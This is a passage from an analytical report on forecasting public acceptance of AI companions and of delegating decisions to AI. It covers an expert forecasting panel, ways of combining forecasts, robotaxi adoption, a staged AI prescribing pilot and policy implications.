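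A forecaster should measure willingness to disclose by asking users themselves, and give more weight to the trend than to the level because people may misjudge what they would do. She should also watch for a growing share of people who say that AI companions harm children, and for companies removing features, since either could precede a reversal. These indicators come from theory and laboratory work, so they should change her probabilities only modestly until they have a track record.

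The forecast should give separate probabilities for a slow change, a sudden rise and a reversal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance of slow change to 39 per cent acceptance, a 10 per cent chance of a rapid rise to 52 per cent, and a 15 per cent chance of a fall to 30 per cent. The average is about 39 per cent, the same as the slow forecast, so reporting only the average would leave out the one-in-four chance that acceptance ends up at least nine points away. If the next survey finds that private approval has risen to twice the level people perceive, she might raise the chance of a rapid rise to 15 per cent, but she would still have no good reason to predict the year it will happen.

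## Asking expert panels and combining their forecasts with models

A forecaster with one survey, no trend and several plausible curves can still ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this about once a month since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The panel predicted both mathematics scores and the use of AI companions, for nearly the same dates and mostly in the same format, so it is the closest thing yet to a controlled comparison between capability forecasts and social ones.

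### How the panel works

The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and has an even chance of falling between the two percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn about $167 a survey and can win prizes for accuracy under scoring rules that, like Brier's, reward honest answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

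The researchers' lists contained about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 completed a survey. The rest of the 339 respondents came through other routes, such as referrals. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents, while employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results, but it can't account for traits that nobody recorded, such as how much respondents like chatbots.

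The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. The mathematics questions were in the first two surveys and the companionship question was in the third, and 23 per cent fewer experts took part after the first survey. None of the four expert groups specialises in loneliness or relationships, but the results of the pandemic tournaments give little reason to assume that psychologists would have done much better.

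### What the experts predicted

Two of the questions were about mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, and its Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate work to problems for specialists. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. The last column shows the range of the middle half of experts' answers.

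| Question | Date | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | End of 2025 | 31% | 27–38% |
| | End of 2027 | 55% | 41–70% |
| | End of 2030 | 75% | 60–90% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| | End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| | End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |
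| US adults who say they use AI for companionship at least daily | Start of 2028 | 10% | 8–15% |
| | Start of 2031 | 15% | 11–25% |
| | Start of 2041 | 30% | 16–40% |

The researchers told panellists that 6 per cent of adults already used AI for companionship every day, a figure from AP-NORC in July 2025. Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts', but the median member of the public expected only 20 per cent to do so by 2041. A tenth of the experts expected more than 60 per cent.

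Experts who gave high forecasts mostly argued that many Americans are lonely, that companions will become much more convincing, and that phones, cars and glasses will make them available all day. One said he missed the assistants in his car and kitchen when they weren't available, although he didn't use them for company. Experts who gave low forecasts thought that most people would find AI companionship unfulfilling, that stigma would persist, and that suicides linked to chatbots would lead to regulation. Both groups mentioned that a quarter of adults under 30 had tried AI for companionship. The optimists saw these young people as the future mainstream, while some sceptics expected the novelty to wear off.

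Much of this disagreement is about the highest share of adults who will use AI companions daily. One panellist compared AI companions with Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Another thought that use would level off at about a quarter of adults, the share he believed went to therapy. Murphy and colleagues suspect that his figure came from a survey in which 23 per cent of adults had received counselling or medication for their mental health in the past year. The survey is a poor guide to daily use because it would count someone who sees a therapist once a month.

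The panel forecast use rather than approval. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 68 per cent of its experts and 67 per cent of the public expected in spring 2026 that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Many of the experts who predict more AI companionship therefore probably don't welcome it.

Forecasts of visibility are also easy to misread as forecasts of adoption. A page that MaxR (2021) opened on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, lists a question about when most Americans will know someone who has dated an AI. The 92 forecasters expected this in October 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. That could happen while such relationships are still very rare. If 0.5 per cent of people openly dated an AI and were spread evenly through the population, about 53 per cent of adults would know one of them, assuming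 every adult knows 150 people well enough to hear about their love lives (1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰).

### What has happened since

Experts and the public both forecast too low a FrontierMath score for 2025. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The experts had seen a baseline of 19 per cent, and their median forecast of 31 per cent had about 55 per cent less error than a forecast of no change. The public's forecast of 27 per cent had 37 per cent less error. The outcome was just inside the median expert's range of 23 to 41 per cent, but more than three-quarters of the experts had given a central forecast below it. The AI enthusiasts in Epoch AI's review had made a much closer forecast months earlier.

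Models have improved since then. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index that combines mathematics tests. The model's score on Tiers 1 to 3 can't be worked out from that record, so 40.7 per cent remains the figure to compare with the panel's forecasts until the 2027 question resolves.

The Millennium Prize forecast looks worse. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The median expert had given a 10 per cent chance that AI would help to solve any of the problems by the end of 2027. If the question resolves as yes, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

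This result fits the pattern of the 2022 tournament, though it doesn't prove on its own that the experts were badly calibrated. The sceptics had argued that language models could only recombine known techniques, and that people had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years. The optimists were right about the outcome, but their favourite evidence concerned a different problem. Many cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said his company was close to solving one of the seven. He later turned out to mean the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics.

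The forecasting question resolves as yes if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. Without a credible report from the institute, the question resolves as no, even if there is a proof. Many sceptical panellists pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made the 2027 date almost impossible. They may have misread the resolution rule, which requires a report rather than a prize. Their 10 per cent forecast was partly a prediction about how quickly an institution would act, although the question was meant to measure capability.

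None of the companionship forecasts has come due yet. The first is for 1 January 2028, and polls from 2027 will count toward it. AP-NORC has published only one figure for daily use, and the more recent American surveys from Pew and Elon University asked whether people used AI for companionship at all, not whether they did so daily.

The experts appear to have been more confident about companionship than about mathematics. For the end of 2030, the median expert's range was 52 to 93 per cent on FrontierMath and 10 to 25 per cent on companionship. The mathematics range is also more than twice as wide in log-odds (2.5 compared with 1.1), which are better than percentage points for comparing a range near the top of the scale with one near the bottom. The experts may have been right to expect a habit to change more slowly than a test score, or they may have stayed too close to the 6 per cent figure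 they had just read.

The panel's forecasts of FrontierMath and companionship can both be checked in January 2028. The companionship forecast of 10 per cent will be more accurate than a prediction of no change only if the poll finds more than 8 per cent. A poll the size of AP-NORC's has a margin of error of about two points at that level, so sampling error could decide which forecast is closer. The comparison will therefore reveal little about skill at forecasting companionship unless daily use stays flat or rises well past 10 per cent.

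### A change of wording that looks like growth

The companionship question also has a flaw in how it defines companionship. AP-NORC asked about "companionship" and let respondents decide what the word meant, but the panel's resolution criterion also accepts polls that ask about emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. If a 2030 poll lists all of these, the figure could rise even if nobody has changed their behaviour.

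In Pew's 2026 survey, 4 per cent of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10 per cent, or 2.5 times as many, used them for emotional support or advice, which suggests how large the effect could be. If adding emotional support multiplied daily use by the same factor, AP-NORC's 6 per cent would become 15 per cent, the figure the panel predicts for 2031. Shimabukuro (2026) notes that the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, cited both Pew figures in August, and he warns against bringing Elon's much broader 27 per cent into the same debate.

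The true effect is probably smaller, because AP-NORC's 6 per cent may already include many people who use AI for emotional support. A broader question could therefore add between almost zero and nine percentage points. Some panellists may also have raised their forecasts to allow for the criterion's wording, so we can't tell how much growth in actual use the panel's 15 per cent implies.

The rule for choosing a poll adds to the problem. Any credible national poll from the previous 12 months can settle the question, and if there are several, the institute will use the most recent reliable one. Suppose AP-NORC repeats its question in March 2030 and finds 7 per cent, and Gallup asks the broader one in October and finds 16 per cent. The institute would use Gallup's figure, and the panel's forecast would look almost perfect. Without Gallup's poll, a forecast of no change would have been far more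 accurate than the panel's. If no suitable poll exists, the institute will run its own, copying earlier wording and asking specifically about companionship. That narrower question would probably produce a lower number.

The mathematics question is better protected against changes in its measure. If Epoch AI changes the FrontierMath problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the original set from April 2025. This may soon matter, because Epoch AI has since updated the benchmark, which now has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The companionship question could have had a similar rule that only AP-NORC's 2025 wording counts.

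Another of the panel's questions shows why forecasters should read the wording before using a number. The researchers asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios of AI progress in 2030. They reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23 per cent, as the chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. The institute later corrected its description. The companionship question asks directly for the share of adults, which avoids this mistake.

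### Why combining forecasts helps

Averaging several forecasts has a mathematical advantage over picking one of them at random:

(average forecast − outcome)² = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average

If three methods predict 6, 10 and 15 per cent and the outcome is 12 per cent, their squared errors are 36, 4 and 9, which average 16.3. The average of the three forecasts is 10.3 per cent, and its squared error is 2.8. The middle forecast was nearly as accurate, but nobody could have known in advance which one to choose.

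The gain from combining forecasts always equals their spread, here 13.6, so it matters much less when every method errs in the same direction. If the outcome were 30 per cent, the average squared error would be about 400, and combining would reduce it only to 387. Averaging a thousand panellists who started from the same 6 per cent and read the same news would not correct an error they shared. A forecaster can often gain more by adding a method with different weaknesses than by adding more experts.

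The practical evidence for combining forecasts is fairly good. Murphy and colleagues cite research from several fields in which the combined forecast beat most of the individual ones, and a simple median did about as well as more elaborate methods. Combining also helped in Goodwin and colleagues' study of new electronics and in the 2022 tournament, although in the tournament it didn't help enough to beat a simple trend. None of these tests combined a panel with an adoption curve to forecast an intimate habit, so the case for doing so here rests on analogy and the formula.

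Murphy and colleagues point out that pooling the probability distributions of well-calibrated forecasters produces a poorly calibrated distribution, which will usually be too wide. This is tolerable when forecasting companionship, because forecasters' ranges for social and commercial quantities have often been too narrow.

### A forecast for 1 January 2031

The forecast below combines four methods to estimate the share of American adults who will say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. It will be checked against the last national poll before 1 January 2031 that repeats AP-NORC's 2025 question and answer options.

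**No change.** The figure stays at 6 per cent.

AP-NORC found that 25 per cent of adults under 30 had ever used AI for companionship, compared with 16 per cent of all adults. If daily use follows the same ratio, about 9.4 per cent of adults under 30 are daily users. With the same rates of entry and death as in the YouGov example, and if nobody who dies was a daily user, generational replacement raises daily use among all adults by 0.016 × (9.4 − 6) + 0.011 × 6, or about 0.12 percentage points a year. Daily use would then rise from 6 to 6.7 per cent in five and a half years.

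An adoption curve for daily companionship has to be estimated from general chatbot use, because fitting a curve takes at least two observations and daily companionship has only one. The panel's 10 per cent for 2028 can't serve as the second, since the final average would then count the panel's opinion twice. Pew measured general chatbot use at 33 per cent in August 2024 and 49 per cent in February 2026. A logistic curve through those points with a ceiling of 75 per cent gives 43 per cent in July 2025 and 73 per cent at the start of 2031. If the share of chatbot users who seek daily company stays the same, companionship grows in proportion, from 6 per cent in July 2025 to 10.2 per cent at the start of 2031. With a ceiling of 60 per cent, the 2031 figure is 8.2 per cent, and with a ceiling of 90 per cent it is 11.7 per cent.

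The assumption that the share stays the same could be wrong. The share could fall if people who start using chatbots late are less interested in talking to one for company, or rise if better products draw in people who now use chatbots only for work.

The median expert on the panel predicts 15 per cent. This may be too high for AP-NORC's question because the panel's criterion is broader, but there is no sound way to calculate a correction.

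The curve and the panel each get a third of the weight, and the first two methods share the remaining third. Those two methods produce almost the same forecast, so weighting every method equally would count the case for stability twice. The weights are otherwise equal because there is no record of how these methods perform on this kind of question.

| Method | Central forecast | 80% range | Weight |
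|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% | 4–10% | 1/6 |
| Generational replacement | 6.7% | 4–11% | 1/6 |
| Adoption curve | 10.2% | 6–18% | 1/3 |
| Expert panel | 15.0% | 6–33% | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 6/6 + 6.7/6 + 10.2/3 + 15/3, or about 10.5 per cent. Equal weights would give 9.5 per cent, so the result depends less on the weights than on which methods are used.

The panel's range comes from widening the median expert's middle range, 10 to 25 per cent, to cover 80 per cent of outcomes. The other three ranges are judgements that allow for polling error and for some real change the method leaves out. Pooling the four distributions by weight gives an 80 per cent range of about 5 to 22 per cent. The pooled median is about 9 per cent, slightly below the average because the distribution extends further upwards than downwards. The pooled distribution gives a 23 per cent chance that the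 poll will find at least the 15 per cent the panel predicts, and a 13 per cent chance that it will find 20 per cent or more.

Someone forecasting the panel's own question should raise the top of the range, perhaps to 30 per cent, because a broader poll might settle it.

### Updating the forecast

A forecaster should decide how she will respond to new data before she sees it, or she may be tempted to explain away a poll that contradicts her. One rule is to multiply each method's weight by a measure of how well it predicted the new poll, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to one:

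new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(poll − prediction)² / (2 × 2²))

The second 2 inside the brackets is the typical error in percentage points. About one point allows for sampling error, and the rest for flaws in the method. The table shows the result if AP-NORC repeats its question at the start of 2028 and finds 7 or 10 per cent.

| Method | Prediction for 2028 | Old weight | Weight after 7% | Weight after 10% |
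|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% | 17% | 24% | 3% |
| Generational replacement | 6.3% | 17% | 25% | 4% |
| Adoption curve | 8.9% | 33% | 34% | 43% |
| Expert panel | 10.0% | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The forecaster then reruns the first three methods from the new figure and keeps the panel's forecast at 15 per cent until the panel answers the question again. Her forecast for 2031 falls to about 9 per cent if the poll result is 7 per cent, and rises to about 13 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

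The Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat old questions from the panel's second year onwards, and any new median should replace the 15 per cent. The median may not change much. The institute reports that when the panel reconsidered AI's likely impact on society by 2040, the average among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a scale whose top level is 10.

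A poll with different wording should not change the weights unless the pollster also asked a random part of the same sample the old question. The Riemann proof should have little effect too, because it has no bearing on the sceptics' arguments that people don't want intimacy with a machine and that legislators will restrict it. It is evidence that the experts underestimate what AI can do, and those who expected unconvincing companions may have made the same mistake.

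## Forecasting acceptance of delegating decisions to AI

People mostly choose for themselves whether to have an AI companion, but a bank, an employer or a regulator often chooses whether an AI system decides on their loans, ranks their job applications or drives their taxis. Delegation can therefore spread among people who dislike it, or stop even when most people are content with it. Forecasting it requires predicting what institutions will do as well as what individuals think.

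### Institutions and default settings

The use of AI to make decisions can change even when people's opinions of it don't. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on small loans, and 20 per cent of customers approve. If customers have to request an AI decision, the system might handle 20 per cent of loans. If the bank makes AI the default and one customer in ten asks for a human instead, the system handles 90 per cent. If the state then makes the bank pay compensation for every loan it wrongly refuses, the bank may switch the system off.

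A forecaster can split the quantity into parts:

share delegated = share of decisions where an institution offers AI × share of those the law allows × (1 − share of people who opt out)

Attitude surveys are most useful for the last part, which may matter least. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Eighty-six per cent of them took part, compared with 49 per cent of employees hired the year before, who had to sign up. More people might opt out of letting AI make a decision, because AI is more controversial than pensions, but many would probably keep the default.

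Stanford HAI describes an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 58 per cent of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53 per cent trusted it for work. At least 5 per cent of employees therefore used it without trusting it, much as many Americans use chatbots while expecting them to weaken relationships.

Some people may like delegating decisions to AI because it distances them from blame, and liability rules can remove that reason. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 12 to 16 per cent when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as maximising profit, and let it report for them. The Ohio bill on AI personhood would reduce the appeal of delegating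 by holding users or owners responsible for harm, and an insurer could have a similar effect by excluding AI decisions from its policies.

Better forecasts of capability would still leave much of this uncertainty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists and other forecasters predicted growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their instructions included a warning that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay the use of capable systems. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, not because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

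### When people refuse a machine's judgement

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between forecasts by a statistical model and forecasts by a human, and paid them for accuracy. One task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Participants who had not seen the model's forecasts mostly chose the model. Those who had watched it make forecasts, including some bad ones, were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

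*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told the same advice came from other people. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, a song's chart position, and how attractive one person would find another. Logg and her colleagues also asked researchers to predict the result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

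The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had generally not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for the algorithm was also weaker when the alternative was their own judgement instead of another person's. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Anyone forecasting acceptance therefore needs to know whose judgement the AI system would replace and whether people will see it fail.

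People are more willing to use a system they can override. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust a model's forecasts. These participants chose the model much more often than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. A very small permitted adjustment worked about as well as a larger one, so people seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have.

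People are less willing to delegate decisions to AI when the stakes are high or the task seems personal. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people rejected a more reliable algorithm more often when an error would have serious consequences. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need to treat each case individually. They preferred humans when either condition was missing, as in therapy or job interviews.

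Medical advice involves both high stakes and a personal relationship. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed people identical advice with different labels. People rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a doctor. A doctor's review of AI advice may therefore not fully reassure patients, even if it satisfies a regulator.

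These experiments are a better guide to the direction of differences in acceptance than to their size, because most involved short tasks or imagined situations and several predate current AI systems. They give a forecaster reason to expect faster acceptance of an AI that sorts invoices than of one that chooses a cancer treatment, but she can't use them to estimate what share of hospitals will use either in 2030.

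### Driverless taxis

The expert panel that forecast daily companionship also predicted what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles would provide. The median expert expected 7 per cent in 2027 and 20 per cent in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 2 and 8 per cent in those years. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 12 per cent, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

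Murphy and colleagues gave the panel a baseline of 0.27 per cent. They divided the 36,000 rides a day that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported in April 2025 by an estimated 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips in the United States. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. That is about 0.5 per cent of the same total. The table shows how fast rides would have to grow from 500,000 a week in mid-November 2026 to reach each forecast by the end of its year, assuming total trips stay constant.

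| Forecast | Share of trips | Rides a week | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2027 | 2% | 1.9 million | 7 months |
| Experts, 2027 | 7% | 6.7 million | 3.6 months |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 8% | 7.6 million | 13 months |
| Public, 2030 | 12% | 11.4 million | 11 months |
| Experts, 2030 | 20% | 19.0 million | 9 months |

Waymo's published ride figure doubled in the 11 months to March 2026 but has not risen since, according to an automated forecast by FutureSearch, which estimates the true number at between 550,000 and 700,000. Official data show slower growth in California, where rides were 50 per cent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Driverless taxis would have about 3 per cent of trips at the end of 2030 if national rides grew at California's rate, and about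 12 per cent if national rides doubled every 11 months.

The experts' 2027 forecast is almost certainly too high. Waymo ran 3,500 vehicles in June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), so each provided about 143 rides a week. At that rate, serving 7 per cent of the market would take about 47,000 vehicles. Waymo has been overoptimistic too. In February its co-chief executive predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo would have to almost double its service in six weeks to reach that. Sherwood News reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect Waymo alone to have 7 per cent of the market by 2030, which is much closer to the superforecasters' view.

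Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He compares capability to the charge in a battery, which builds quickly but discharges slowly. Adoption is slow because companies enter one city after another and deal with each set of rules. His own medians were 2.2 per cent for 2027 and 17.3 per cent for 2030, which assume that the share roughly doubles every year. He warned that an accident and a regulatory backlash could stop growth for a year, which would cut his 2030 forecast to about 8.7 per cent.

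The national figure also averages over large local differences. Robotaxis took about 15 per cent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix, according to estimates by the data firm YipitData reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). If they took 15 per cent of trips in cities with a third of the national market, their national share would be 5 per cent. To reach 20 per cent, they would need about 40 per cent of trips in cities with half the market. A forecaster could separately predict robotaxis' share of trips in the cities where they operate and those cities' share of the national market. The second number depends heavily on permits.

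### A regulator's order and public trust

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars controlling traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

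Waymo says that over 270 million miles its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. That average covers all roads, so it is little help in judging how the cars handle freeway construction zones, and similar incidents had continued after Waymo made corrections in May. The regulator may therefore have been right to issue the order, though it could also be a case of algorithm aversion, in which a few visible errors outweigh a good average. A forecaster who expects visible errors to provoke restrictions doesn't need to decide which explanation is correct.

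Public trust in self-driving cars has risen and fallen much more than a smooth curve would suggest. AAA, an American motoring organisation, has repeatedly asked whether people are afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The figures below come from Fortune (2017), Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

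| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2018, after fatal crashes | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear fell by 17 points in eight years, or about two points a year, but it rose by 10 points between one pair of consecutive surveys in the table and by 13 between another. A forecaster who extended a line through the 2018 and 2022 figures would have expected about 50 per cent in 2023 and missed by 18 points. The trend is less favourable on other questions. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined over those years, while comfort with automated trains increased.

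A robotaxi company can grow despite this, because it needs only a willing minority in the cities it serves. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Only 25 per cent would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but that is far more than the 7 per cent who had ridden in one. Some passengers may prefer having no driver. The USC Schaeffer Center found that Los Angeles residents felt safer from harassment in robotaxis than with human drivers, though not safer from accidents.

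Experience could raise trust, but it is unclear from the survey by how much. Seventy-two per cent of past riders felt comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else, but people who were already comfortable were presumably more likely to try it. Even if riding caused the whole difference, doubling the share of adults who had ridden to 14 per cent would raise overall comfort by less than four percentage points. Three-quarters of all adults wanted a way to take manual control, and riders were no less likely than others to want one. This fits the finding that people value the power to override a machine.

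### Hours worked with AI

The panel also forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist. The median expert expected 18 per cent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10 per cent. (Stanford HAI's summary misprints the experts' figure as 80 per cent.) The median expert gave a 75 per cent chance that the share would reach at least 9 per cent.

Panellists saw a baseline of 2 per cent, but the economists who had produced it later revised their estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The panellists' forecast of 18 per cent was nine times the baseline they saw, but only about 4.4 times the revised midpoint. We can't tell whether experts would have kept their forecast or raised it if they had seen 4.1 per cent.

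In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the share of US work hours assisted by AI at 5.7 per cent in August 2025. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* lists the expert panel's median forecasts as 4 per cent for 2025, which this estimate already exceeds, and 8 per cent for 2027. A straight line through the November 2024 and August 2025 figures reaches 8 per cent in September 2026 and about 17 per cent at the end of 2030, close to the experts' forecast. If the share instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach about 59 per cent in 2030. Two measurements nine months apart can't show which path is right, just as two surveys couldn't determine the ceiling for companionship.

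Assisted work hours also measure delegation imperfectly. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract adds an assisted hour, but she still decides what to do. If an AI agent drafts and sends routine contracts overnight, she has delegated much more, possibly without adding any assisted hours. Employers can also build AI into software so that workers stop noticing it and leave it out of their survey answers. A forecaster interested in delegation should track how many decisions AI systems complete without a person's approval, and keep the work-hours forecast as a guide to how much people use AI.

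### Permission in stages

Regulators sometimes grant an AI system more independence as it treats more people. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's stages.

| Patients | Human check |
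|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | A doctor approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | A doctor reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | A doctor checks a weekly sample |

The design has several features that make people more willing to delegate. Acne is rarely dangerous, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and at first a doctor can overrule it before the patient receives anything.

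The risk of a visible error rises at the second stage. Suppose the AI makes a wrong choice for 1 per cent of patients. The chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 patients is 63 per cent, but a doctor should catch it in time. Among the next 400, the chance is 98 per cent, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment before a doctor reviews the decision. A forecaster who expects a backlash should therefore consider it more likely after the 100th patient than before.

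Stages also let her replace a vague question, such as whether people will accept AI doctors, with events she can date. If the pilot takes ten patients a week, it will reach the 100th in mid-December 2026 and the 500th in late September 2027. At 40 patients a week, it would reach the 500th around New Year. She might give a 70 per cent chance that enough patients enrol to reach the 500th by the end of September 2027, and a 90 per cent chance that, if they do, the state won't stop the pilot first. Her forecast that the pilot will reach its 500th patient by then would be 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. Before publishing it, she should check that the state or the company will release patient numbers.

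She could also predict whether Utah will add oral drugs to the list by a given date, or whether another state will approve a similar pilot. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, which shows some willingness to extend permission. These events would measure officials' acceptance, and only indirectly patients'. Surveying Utah residents before and after each stage would show whether public approval follows.

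Waymo's freeway service already has a short record of this kind. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026, resumed gradually from late July and stopped again in November. At a rate of two halts in about nine and a half months of service, another halt within a year of resuming would be about 92 per cent likely. But two events are a weak basis for a rate, and Waymo will presumably try to fix the fault, so a forecaster might reasonably start nearer 60 per cent and revise the estimate after each month without an incident.

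## Using the forecasts in law and policy

Legislators often have to act before anyone can forecast well. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

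Senator Steve Padilla, an author of California's newest chatbot law, had the second half of the dilemma in mind when he said in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that the state wants to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". The first half applies too. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) lists the harms that worry researchers, and notes that there is little experimental evidence on whether AI companions make people less tolerant of conflict with other humans.

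### What a capability forecast leaves out

Legislators might learn from a capability forecast that AI companions will hold convincing video calls by 2031. They would still need to know whether voters will support a restriction, whether users will obey it and how many people it will hurt.

Forecasts of acceptance help with the first question. The invented ten-year forecast put the chance of acceptance passing half at 10 per cent, so a rule that would last only while acceptance stayed below half would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years. But people can approve of a practice and still want to regulate it, as most drinkers presumably do with the minimum drinking age. A forecaster should therefore also poll people about the rule itself.

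A ban gradually becomes less effective as more people are willing to evade it. It is easiest to enforce when a few large companies supply nearly everyone, and hardest when people can use a foreign service or run a model on their own computers. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants had already moved their companions to another company's system. Suppose 15 per cent of users would evade a ban while AI partners are disreputable, and 60 per cent once they are respectable. The ban would stop 85 per cent of users in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

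The number of people a later rule would affect depends on adoption. The United States has about 270 million adults, so AP-NORC's 6 per cent means about 16 million daily users in mid-2025. The combined forecast of 10.5 per cent for the start of 2031 means about 28 million, with an 80 per cent range of roughly 14 to 59 million. If one daily user in ten would suffer badly from losing a companion, a ban would hurt 1.6 million people in mid-2025 and 2.8 million at the start of 2031. On this forecast, the number of daily users would grow by about 2.2 million a year while legislators waited for better evidence of harm.

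The one-in-ten figure is invented, and regular use is a poor measure of dependence. Muldoon and Mullally surveyed 1,160 Britons aged 18 to 24 and found that four in five had interacted with an AI companion, about half of them regularly, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit".

### The forecasts behind current rules

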